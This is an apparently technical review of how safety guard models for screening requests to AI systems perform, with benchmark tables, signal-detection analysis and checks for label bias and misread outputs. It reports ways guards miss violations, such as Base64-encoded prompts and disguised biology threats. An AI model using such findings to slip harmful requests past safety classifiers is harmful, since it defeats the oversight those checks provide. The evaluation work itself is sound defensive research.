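| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 2024 | – | 0.73 |
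| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 2025 | 1.91 million | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 2025 | 1.19 million | 0.85 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 2026 | 2.80 million | 0.88 |
| PolyGuard | 8B | 2025 | 1.91 million | 0.91 |

Five guards fall below both versions of the line, and Llama Guard 2 falls between the two versions. The three smallest models in the test, each with around half a billion parameters, beat all of these guards by a wide margin. YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which got 0.87. Across all 18 guards, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of the parameter count is only about 0.05.

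Llama Guard 4 misses violations much more often than it flags compliant prompts. If its false-positive rate were 5%, for instance, its F1 of 0.67 would correspond to a recall of about 52%, so it would miss nearly half of violations. Its J would be 0.47, well above the 0 of a classifier that flags everything or nothing.

Scores correlate more closely with the size of the training set than with the size of the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that more data may help, but they note that the guards also differ in data quality and training details. WildGuard scored 0.86 after training on 86,759 examples, so millions of examples are not essential.

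TRACE probably overstates how well the better guards perform. Its compliant prompts come from ordinary conversations and its violations from a purpose-built attack collection, so a guard can score well by recognising the style of an attack. Few of the compliant prompts are likely to be hard negatives. Two guard developers have published comparisons that support TRACE's finding about size. On a robustness test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Qwen3Guard 0.6B had a false-positive rate of 7% and a miss rate of 14%, against 4% and 26% for an 8-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA. In *Exstill* (2026), which used 72,229 items in six languages, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points lower in English than a guard a third of its size. Both developers have their own products to promote, which is more reason to distrust their rankings of those products than their comparisons of other companies'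 guards.

### Fourteen guards on mostly toxic text

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards with 110 million to 20 billion parameters on 79,331 items. They concluded that "larger is not safer", chiefly because Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, 84%, while Llama Guard 4 12B had 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had 25%. Because 54.7% of the items are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71, and eight of the 14 guards scored lower than that.

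The result depends heavily on the test items. About 85% of them, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments labeled using an automatic toxicity score. A fragment may be profane without asking for anything. Only two of the sources, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are collections of harmful requests. The last column of the table gives recall on the 257 items they contribute.

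| Guard | Recall, all items | False-positive rate | J | Recall, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | 99.6% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 64% | 24% | 0.40 | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 0.38 | 73% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 0.34 | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 0.22 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 25% | 7% | 0.18 | 82% |

The two large guards that look poor overall catch more violations than Qwen3Guard 4B on harmful requests. They miss toxic fragments, which matters much less for screening requests to an AI system than for moderating a forum. The two request collections contain no compliant items, so they cannot be used to measure how often these guards over-flag.

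Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on how its "controversial" verdict is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the model's recall from 84% to 47%, which would move it from first to tenth place, and lowers its false-positive rate from 46% to about 7%. Its ability to tell the two classes apart, measured by J, barely changes (0.38 versus 0.40), so this choice alone can make the same 4-billion-parameter guard appear to over-flag or under-flag.

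Harsh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.21 between recall and the logarithm of the parameter count, with a p-value of 0.48. (Their text calls the relation inverse, but the coefficient is positive.) Recall is an odd measure to use here, because a model can maximise it by flagging everything. The correlation between J and the same measure of size is about 0.6, but nearly all of that comes from three classifiers with 110 to 270 million parameters that are not generative language models. One of them detects impoliteness and another hate speech. Among the other 11 guards the correlation is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean anything with so few models.

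### Two recent small general models

Most of the guards above were trained for the task. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested a recent small general model that was not, and found it degenerate. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 steps taken by AI agents, such as sending an email or making a payment, of which 352 are unsafe. The guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed action, then decides whether to block the action. This is harder than judging a request alone, but the guard can make the same two kinds of error.

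Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model in the study, blocked 6.5% of the steps. Since 29% were unsafe, its recall could be at most about 22%. It actually caught 12.8% of the unsafe steps and blocked 3.9% of the safe ones, for a J of 0.09. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore labelled it degenerate and left it out of their conclusions about how translation affects verdicts. The exclusion makes sense, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer will look robust to any change in its input.

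Several details make a technical fault unlikely. The serving software forced open models to answer in the required format, so malformed output should not account for the passes. Adding a stray space changed only 0.4% of the model's verdicts, and rewording the user's request in English changed at most 2.5%. Other small models could distinguish unsafe steps from safe ones with the same prompt, though imperfectly. Qwen 3.5 4B caught 98.9% of the unsafe steps and blocked 37.1% of the safe ones, while Gemma 4 12B caught all of the unsafe steps and blocked 30.3% of the safe ones. However, the study did not vary the guard's instructions or cutoff for E2B, so it shows that this configuration is degenerate but not whether another prompt would fix the problem.

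A 3-billion-parameter general model gave a more encouraging result in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems from 17 developers and has no guard vendor among its authors. Its main test of requests has 1,100 harmful and 300 benign items. Mistral's Ministral 3B, turned into a classifier with only a prompt, flagged 92.9% of the harmful requests and 1.7% of the benign ones. Another general model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 93.5% of the harmful requests, and the leader, Qwen3Guard 8B, flagged 94.9%. Neither general model differed significantly from the leader.

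Ministral's result deserves some suspicion, as the authors acknowledged. It scored about 97% in their first run, well ahead of every other system, but they noticed that another Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. After they had a different model paraphrase those items, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's changed materially. Its high score is probably still genuine, but the test excludes borderline content. Waibl and colleagues used four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, and counted harmless requests as benign even when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. Ministral 3B caught 74.4% of the attacks and flagged 29.3% of the benign prompts. A small general model can thus do very well on plain requests and still over-flag harmless ones that look like attacks.

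### The conflict over ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma severely over-flagged in TRACE. Wu and colleagues found that both the 2B and 9B models had a much higher false-positive rate than miss rate. Hu found the reverse for the 9B model, which flagged 3.8% of benign items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Harsh and colleagues found that the 2B model also under-flagged, flagging 12% of benign items and missing 55% of harmful ones.

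Narrow policies may help explain Hu's results, but not those of Wu and colleagues. ShieldGemma's standard policies cover four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Hu used the model's native interface with this coverage and attributes many of the misses to it, since BeaverTails includes harms that none of the four policies forbids. The violations in TRACE range even more widely, including data privacy, cybersecurity and reckless financial advice. A narrow policy would cause more misses there, but Wu and colleagues observed the opposite.

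Operators can also write their own policy for ShieldGemma. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, gave the 9B model a custom guideline that adds fraud, privacy abuse and other harms to the usual ones. A broad guideline like this, or a lower threshold, could make the model flag compliant prompts more often, but should also make it catch more violations.

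The 2B model in TRACE had an F1 of 0.49 and a false-positive rate above its miss rate. With 53% of entries unsafe, this is possible only if it flagged more than 52% of the compliant prompts and a smaller share of the violations, so its J must be negative. Reading a guard's answers the wrong way round makes it appear to flag compliant prompts more often than violations, which a broad policy or a low threshold does not normally do. The mistake would be easy to make because ShieldGemma answers yes when content violates the policy, as Harsh and colleagues note in describing their own set-up, whereas a program written for the question "Is this safe?" would read yes as a pass.

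A second clue that ShieldGemma's answers may have been reversed comes from prompts that an attacker has encoded, for example in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. On this part of TRACE, the 2B and 9B models have identical F1 scores for every language and type of text. A guard that flagged all 241 English and 30 Chinese items would get exactly these nine scores. If the answers were reversed, ShieldGemma passed everything it could not decode, and several other guards did pass every encoded violation among the prompts. This clue is weaker than the negative J because Llama Guard 2 has almost the same scores on the encoded prompts, and some guards may simply flag text they can't read.

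The 9B model's F1 of 0.60 fits either reading, so the question remains open. But two separate tests found that ShieldGemma under-flags, and TRACE's contradictory result implies that at least the 2B model performs worse than chance. The more likely explanation is that ShieldGemma under-flags and TRACE mishandled its output. An operator can rule out the same mistake by sending any new guard a few blatant violations and a few plainly harmless requests before trusting its error rates.

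### What size predicts

Models from different families differ in training data, policy and age as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences, and they usually show the larger model doing better, though by widely varying amounts. The scores below are F1 for the guards in TRACE and J for the rest, so they can be compared only within the same row.

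| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B: 0.48 | 8B: 0.73 | TRACE prompts, F1 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B: 0.84 | 8B: 0.91 | TRACE prompts, F1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B: 0.85 | 8B: 0.88 | TRACE prompts, F1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B: 0.88 | 8B: 0.88 | TRACE prompts, F1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.59 | 32B: 0.73 | Safety-Flag, J |
| Ministral | 3B: 0.45 | 14B: 0.59 | BELLS-O jailbreaks, J |
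| Gemma 4 | E2B: 0.09 | 12B: 0.70 | LinguaGuardBench, J |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4B: 0.62 | 9B: 0.60 | LinguaGuardBench, J |

Using a larger model helps most when the smaller one hardly works at all. If the smaller one already works, a model with many times more parameters may score only a few points higher, or no higher. Larger models also tend to reduce one type of error more than the other. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models, each made up of a newer or larger model and an older or smaller one. In five pairs, the newer or larger model flagged fewer benign prompts, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, Ministral 14B had a false-positive rate of 9.7%, compared with 29.3% for the 3B model, but it detected 68.3% of attacks, compared with 74.4%.

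Size therefore gives some indication of how well a model can tell violations from compliant requests, but only among otherwise similar models. It does not indicate whether a weak model will flag everything or nothing. The risk looks greatest for general models of around 2 billion parameters or fewer that have had no safety training. Gemma 3 1B in Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark and Gemma 4 E2B both let nearly everything through, but they belong to the same family, and Gemma 3 1B flagged about half the requests under a different procedure. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a further hint about the size at which these failures stop. In its test of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), every model of 4 billion parameters or more flagged none of the 125 benign prompts, which included 50 hard negatives. With enough suitable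 training, a guard model can work well at half a billion parameters.

Some of these results are less useful for choosing a model now because the models tested are old. The general models in Safety-Flag came out between 2023 and early 2025, and newer small models have replaced all of them. Llama-3.1-8B's 85% is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can flag almost everything, but poor evidence of how one released in 2026 would behave. The guards below the line in TRACE are also from 2023 to 2025, while the best of the half-billion-parameter guards is from 2026. However, Gemma 4 E2B shows that a recent model can still perform poorly.

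## Why a weak signal and a fixed bias give all-or-nothing answers

Signal detection theory separately describes how well an observer can distinguish two things and how readily the observer gives one of the two answers. Psychologists developed it for people trying to detect faint signals, but it also applies to a classifier that flags or passes requests. It explains why a model with little ability to recognise violations can flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. It also gives a way to test whether a different threshold would help.

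### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose a classifier gives every request a score, such as the probability of the word "yes". The scores of violations form one bell-shaped curve, the scores of compliant requests form another, and the two overlap. The classifier flags every request above its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both follow from the error rates:

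d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A classifier with a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If c is negative, the threshold is below the midpoint and the classifier leans towards flagging, while a positive c means it leans towards passing.

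Three of the general models that Hu tested in Safety-Flag have these values, calculated from their average error rates:

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 2.0 | −0.4 |

Llama and Gemma catch the same share of violations, but Llama does so by flagging most requests, whether they are violations or not. OLMo's d′, which measures how well a model separates violations from benign requests, is three times Llama's. OLMo's low recall comes partly from a threshold that is too high, whereas Llama appears to separate the two kinds of request too poorly for a better threshold to help much.

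### How a fixed lean overwhelms a weak signal

Let x be the position of a request relative to the midpoint, in standard deviations. Violations have an average x of d′/2 and compliant requests an average of −d′/2. The evidence that x provides is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at that point. For normal curves of equal width, this is

(x + d′/2)²/2 − (x − d′/2)²/2 = d′·x.

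A request one standard deviation above the midpoint is about 7.4 times as common among violations as among compliant requests if d′ is 2, but only 1.5 times as common if d′ is 0.4. Even a fairly unusual request therefore gives a weak model little evidence of whether it is a violation.

Now add a constant b, which pushes every request towards the same answer. It may come from the prompt, the answer labels or the training data. The classifier flags a request when

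d′·x + b > 0, or equivalently x > −b/d′.

The threshold is therefore at c = −b/d′, so the same bias moves it further when the model is weaker. With b = 2 and d′ = 0.4, the threshold is five standard deviations below the midpoint, and the model flags practically every request. With the same b and d′ = 2, the threshold is only one standard deviation below the midpoint, which gives a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 50%. This stronger model over-flags badly, but its answers still depend on the request. With b = −2, the weak model flags practically nothing, while the stronger one still catches half of the violations.

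The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate for several combinations.

| d′ | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58% / 42% | 99.7% / 98.9% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 69% / 31% | 93% / 69% | 99% / 93% | 7% / 0.6% |
| 2 | 84% / 16% | 93% / 31% | 98% / 50% | 50% / 2% |
| 3 | 93% / 7% | 97% / 12% | 98% / 20% | 80% / 2% |

For the Safety-Flag models, b = −c·d′ gives a lean towards flagging of about 0.5 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. Gemma's lean is stronger, but its higher sensitivity keeps the damage small. If Llama had Gemma's lean, it would flag 97% of compliant requests. With OLMo's lean of about −0.8, it would flag 1% of compliant requests and 3% of violations. A lean that would do limited harm to a better model can therefore make a weak one flag almost everything or almost nothing.

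Training for accuracy on unbalanced data has the same effect. If a share p of the training examples are violations, the most accurate rule adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the evidence, so that

b = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A training set with 88% violations gives a b of 2, and one with 12% gives a b of −2. On the second set, a model with a d′ of 0.4 would get 58% of its answers right with its threshold at the midpoint, but 88% by never flagging, which is the best it can do. A model with a d′ of 2 can get 92% right by flagging half of the violations and few compliant requests, so training still rewards it for telling the two apart.

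A smaller imbalance is enough to make a weak model flag almost nothing. With one violation for every three compliant requests, the most accurate rule flags about 0.5% of violations for the weak model and 67% for the stronger one. Training may therefore have worked as intended even if a weak classifier never flags anything.

### Evidence from language models

This simplified derivation assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide, that b is the same for every request, and that a weak model's evidence is small compared with b. A model gives a constant answer when the offset of its scores from the threshold is large relative to their spread. If a weak model's scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the policy, it will give a mixture of answers, most of them little better than guesses. Llama 3.1 8B did roughly this in its most accurate run on Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark.

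*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measured that ratio in models answering yes/no questions. In the most common failure, "yes" scored higher than "no" on every trial, and its average lead was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, accuracy fell as the ratio grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was no better than chance beyond about two standard deviations. This fits the derivation, because a normal curve centred two standard deviations from the threshold has 98% of its area on one side. Correcting the bias with a single number removed much of the variation between prompts. So a model can give the same answer every time even though its scores contain a usable ranking.

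Other models give a constant answer and also lack a usable ranking of the inputs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model on three collections of texts, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model, training stage and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

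Laubrock then calculated d′ from the models' underlying scores. Many values were close to zero and some were clearly negative, including −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 8B on newspaper texts. A constant bias cannot explain a negative d′, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. The models must have treated some typical features of human writing as signs of AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the same texts well, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the models did not use it properly in their answers.

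The same study comes close to testing the formula for b. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise every score of an ideal observer by ln 16, or 2.77, and leave sensitivity unchanged. On average, c moved by 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14. However, the raw models' scores moved by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount, while the scores of five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The shift also varied a lot from text to text in the post-trained models, so a single constant b is only an approximation.

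A larger comparison supports the prediction that weak models can fail in either direction. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Twelve models had very low sensitivity, and their shares of "yes" answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine bias. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small leaned toward opposite answers. In several families, the bias was less visible in larger models, which Dong and colleagues attribute partly to higher sensitivity.

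They also trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had shifted towards "yes". This made all four more biased towards "yes" without significantly changing their sensitivity. On five other benchmarks, their AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one) changed by less than 0.02.

None of these three studies tested request classifiers. The closest evidence comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which measured how often 13 chat models refused safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusing prompts. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51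 to 0.36 but did not reliably change d′, which stayed near 2.4.

Their results also show that a larger model can have a weaker signal. The lowest d′ in the test, 0.98, belonged to a 70-billion-parameter model, while a 4-billion-parameter model reached 2.11. The exact values are uncertain because a language model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105. Llama-3.1-8B had a d′ of 1.79 here, far above its 0.4 in Safety-Flag, but the two values aren't directly comparable because d′ describes a model on a particular task, and the tasks and test items differ.

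### Why one confusion table can mislead

The assumption of equally wide curves may be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by comparing the probabilities they gave to their own correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. If the curves are equally wide, plotting z(recall) against z(false-positive rate) at every threshold gives a line with a slope of 1. All the slopes were below 1, some as low as 0.52, so the scores of correct answers were more spread out than those of incorrect ones.

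If the scores of violations are likewise more spread out than those of compliant requests, the usual formula makes an over-flagging model look weaker than it is. With a slope of 0.6, the calculated d′ falls by 0.8 as the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 84%, even though only the threshold has moved. Llama's d′ of 0.4 in Safety-Flag could be an underestimate for this reason.

Hu's results after swapping the two answer letters give another reason to doubt the simple theory. Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its recall fell only from 100% to 97%. The new rates give a d′ of 2.3. Either the letters affected the model's ability to judge the requests, or its original answers hid much of that ability. OLMo's results on Ethics fit the theory better. The swap moved its c from 1.4 to −1.3, from extreme under-flagging to extreme over-flagging, but its d′ rose only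 from 1.0 to 1.4.

The formula fails when a classifier gives every request the same answer, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the number of requests in each class. This gives a d′ of about zero for a classifier that flags all 105 violations and all 120 compliant requests. d′ would be the same even if every violation had scored higher than every compliant request, because the flags don't show the order of the scores.

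For less extreme classifiers, one table of error rates can still give a provisional diagnosis. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test of agent guards, Gemma 4 E2B's error rates give a d′ of 0.6, and the best threshold would raise its J from 0.09 to only about 0.25. Qwen 3.5 4B's error rates give a d′ of 2.6, and the best threshold could raise its J from 0.62 to about 0.81, so much of its over-flagging looks like a threshold problem. Both estimates depend on the equal-width assumption, and the models' actual scores would give a better answer.

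### Reading the scores and sweeping the threshold

The test needs labelled requests from the classifier's intended use, with enough of both classes. The operator runs the classifier once on each request and records the difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no", or whichever verdict words it uses. This difference is safer to store than the rounded probability. If a model is extremely confident, many probabilities may round to exactly 0 or 1, which loses the ranking among those requests.

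The operator then sweeps the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest and calculates recall and the false-positive rate at each step. Suppose three violations score 0.040, 0.020 and 0.007, and four compliant requests score 0.030, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.001. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier looks useless:

| Threshold | Violations flagged (of 3) | Compliant requests flagged (of 4) | J |
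|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.035 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.015 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.006 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

AUROC summarises the whole sweep. If every violation is paired with every compliant request, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the violation scores higher, with ties counting as half. Here, three violations and four compliant requests make twelve pairs. The highest-scoring violation scores higher than all four compliant requests, the next scores higher than three, and the last scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Adding the same amount to every raw score would not change the AUROC.

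For normal curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal curve below v. A d′ of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61, a d′ of 1 to 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. For these curves, J is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint, which is the b = 0 column of the earlier table. At an AUROC of 0.61, even that threshold gives a recall of 58% with a false-positive rate of 42%.

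If a classifier flags everything or nothing but has a high AUROC, its threshold is wrong and moving it should help. If its AUROC is near 0.5, no threshold will help, because moving it adds or removes flags on violations and compliant requests at about the same rate. Values in between allow some improvement, which the sweep shows. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, the program may have swapped the two answers, which is worth checking. If it hasn't, the model is responding to something more common in compliant requests than in violations.

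Published results often leave out the scores needed for this diagnosis. *Shieldstral* reports that the 3-billion-parameter base model, before any safety training, never predicted a violation on one of the paper's validation sets. The paper gives only the model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so a reader can't tell whether the model couldn't rank the content or was just strongly biased towards "no".

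Some hosted models do not return token probabilities, so an operator needs a substitute. Hu compared three signals for identifying a classifier's likely errors. Token probabilities worked best for all six general models. A stated confidence from 1 to 10 worked less well, and agreement among five repeated answers worked worst for five of the six. An operator can still use either substitute for a rough threshold sweep, but with far fewer possible thresholds.

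### Six guards on 73 biology tasks

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, an August 2026 test by the biology software company LatchBio, shows what happens when the scores contain no useful ranking. LatchBio ran six open guard models on 33 tasks it classed as threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. It put each task's data file directly in the prompt, ran each guard three times per task and took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard received a written biosecurity policy, while the other four used their built-in categories.

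LatchBio gives enough detail to calculate J for four of the guards:

| Guard | Threats flagged (of 33) | Legitimate tasks flagged (of 40) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 | −0.03 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 5 | −0.03 |
| Shieldstral, at its most accurate threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for its J runs from about −0.01 to 0.40, so even this result is barely distinguishable from always giving the same answer. Nemotron erred the other way, accepting 88% of the legitimate tasks but catching only 9% of the threats.

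Shieldstral's average score was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for legitimate tasks. Both are far below its default threshold of 0.5, so at first the threshold seems badly placed. Mistral describes the score as calibrated and says users can set a threshold on it or use it for ranking. An operator who saw the model missing threats might therefore lower the threshold.

The sweep shows that this would not have worked. Shieldstral's AUROC was 0.41, so a random legitimate task usually scored higher than a random threat. No threshold got more than 40 of the 73 answers right, the same number a classifier would get by never flagging anything. The most aggressive threshold that LatchBio reports caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the legitimate tasks.

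A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.54 for that AUROC. This includes 0.5, so the ranking may be random rather than reversed, and inverting the scores would be a poor fix. But the interval excludes any AUROC high enough to make Shieldstral useful on tasks like these, so even allowing for the small sample, there is no good case for moving the threshold.

The result is weaker evidence of how Shieldstral performs in general. LatchBio built the benchmark itself and disguised some of the threats as ordinary research, which makes them hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. The prompts also contained long stretches of biological data that differ greatly from ordinary chat messages. LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks were outside the usual range of some of the guards, and it tried only one wording of the question for Shieldstral. *Shieldstral* reports an average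 F1 of 84.9% for the model on ordinary text-safety benchmarks. An operator planning to use it in a specialist field should therefore measure its AUROC on requests from that field before choosing a threshold.

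## Causes in the prompt, the labels and the handling of output

A classifier can flag everything or nothing because of how its prompt words the question, which labels it must answer with, or how a program reads its output. An operator can test for these causes by changing one of them and rerunning the same requests. None of the tests requires retraining, and some don't need labelled requests.

### Label bias

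A model has a label bias if it tends to choose one answer word, letter or position whatever the input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few labelled examples, had it label a new text, and traced its label bias to three causes.

GPT-3 tended to choose the label that was most common among the examples (majority-label bias) and the label nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of GPT-3's answers were "negative". It also tended to choose words common in its pre-training text (common-token bias). When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

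Newer small models have problems similar to GPT-3's. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), prompts with one example of each class seemed to make Llama 3.1 8B over-predict the positive label and Qwen 2.5 the negative one. An operator who adds examples of flagged and passed requests to a prompt should therefore compare how many requests are flagged before and after the change.

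Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, asked 12 open models yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. All 12 leaned moderately towards "no", though larger and instruction-tuned versions usually leaned less. On one set of reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time and got 59% right. After Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for this label bias, which had hidden most of the model's ability, it got 88% right. The instruction-tuned version gave its preferred answer only 63% of the time and got 87% right without correction.

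*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A lean towards "no" causes under-flagging if the prompt asks whether a request violates the policy, but over-flagging if it asks whether the request complies.

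### Swapping the labels

In Safety-Flag, option A meant "flag" and option B "do not flag". Hu reran four models on three of the benchmarks (XSTest, Ethics and WildGuard) with the letters exchanged, and again with the instructions reworded but the letters unchanged. Among the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed the direction of error in four, and the rewording in one. The averages over the three benchmarks show more than that count does:

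| Model | Original: false-positive / miss rate | J | Letters swapped | J | Instructions reworded | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 7% | 0.05 | 37% / 11% | 0.52 | 62% / 9% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% / 6% | 0.66 | 8% / 25% | 0.67 | 32% / 4% | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6% / 43% | 0.51 | 36% / 12% | 0.52 | 12% / 26% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% / 25% | 0.60 | 14% / 20% | 0.66 | 16% / 27% | 0.57 |

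Gemma and OLMo account for all four reversals. They exchanged one kind of error for the other while J hardly changed, as expected if the swap altered only their bias. Llama still over-flagged after the swap, so it does not count as a reversal, but its result matters more. Its false-positive rate fell by 51 points and its J rose from near zero to 0.52. Much of the over-flagging that made Llama look useless in Safety-Flag therefore came from a preference for option A, which an operator could not have detected from the direction of error alone.

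The swap cannot show whether Llama prefers the letter A or the option that comes first, because it changed both. Yes/no questions are more ambiguous still. As Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out, "yes" is a word, a position in the printed list and a verdict all at once. Varying the question's polarity and the printed order independently separates the effect of position from the other two. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang adds versions with neutral labels such as A and B. For a request classifier, varying polarity and order means four versions of the prompt, and three kinds of constant answer would give these results:

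| Question, with options in printed order | Always answers "no" | Always picks the first option | Always decides "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the request violate the policy? Yes / no | Passes all | Flags all | Flags all |
| Does the request violate the policy? No / yes | Passes all | Passes all | Flags all |
| Does the request comply with the policy? Yes / no | Flags all | Passes all | Flags all |
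| Does the request comply with the policy? No / yes | Flags all | Flags all | Flags all |

A model that rejects whatever the question proposes would give the same results as one that prefers the word "no", so only the neutral labels can distinguish them.

Huang used the full design on ten frontier models and a set of moral dilemmas, measuring each bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had a combined bias of −0.91, made up of a strong preference for the word "no" and a weaker one for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang reversed the question, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict itself. Frontier models can therefore have label bias too. A model with a bias like Luna's could pass an ordinary swap test, so a flag count and a threshold sweep on labelled requests are still needed.

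The simplest summary of a swap test is the flip rate, which *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) defines as the share of items whose answer changes when the two options trade places. It can be calculated without labelled data. On questions about social bias, gpt-oss-20B had flip rates between 2.5% and 6.4%. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), reversing the order of the labels changed 8.5% of predictions even for the most consistent model, GPT-5.4. A flip rate of a few per cent is therefore not a concern, but Llama's was at least 64% on the harmless XSTest prompts.

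As another quick check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the input with "N/A" to see which answer the model preferred when there was nothing to judge. With two balanced examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 62%. A request classifier that flags "N/A" clearly leans towards flagging, but a pass doesn't show the opposite lean, because an empty request breaks no policy and passing it may simply be correct.

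An operator should run these checks with the exact prompt the classifier will use. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated each model's lean under one prompt format and used it to correct answers under another. The correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 65 of 624 cases.

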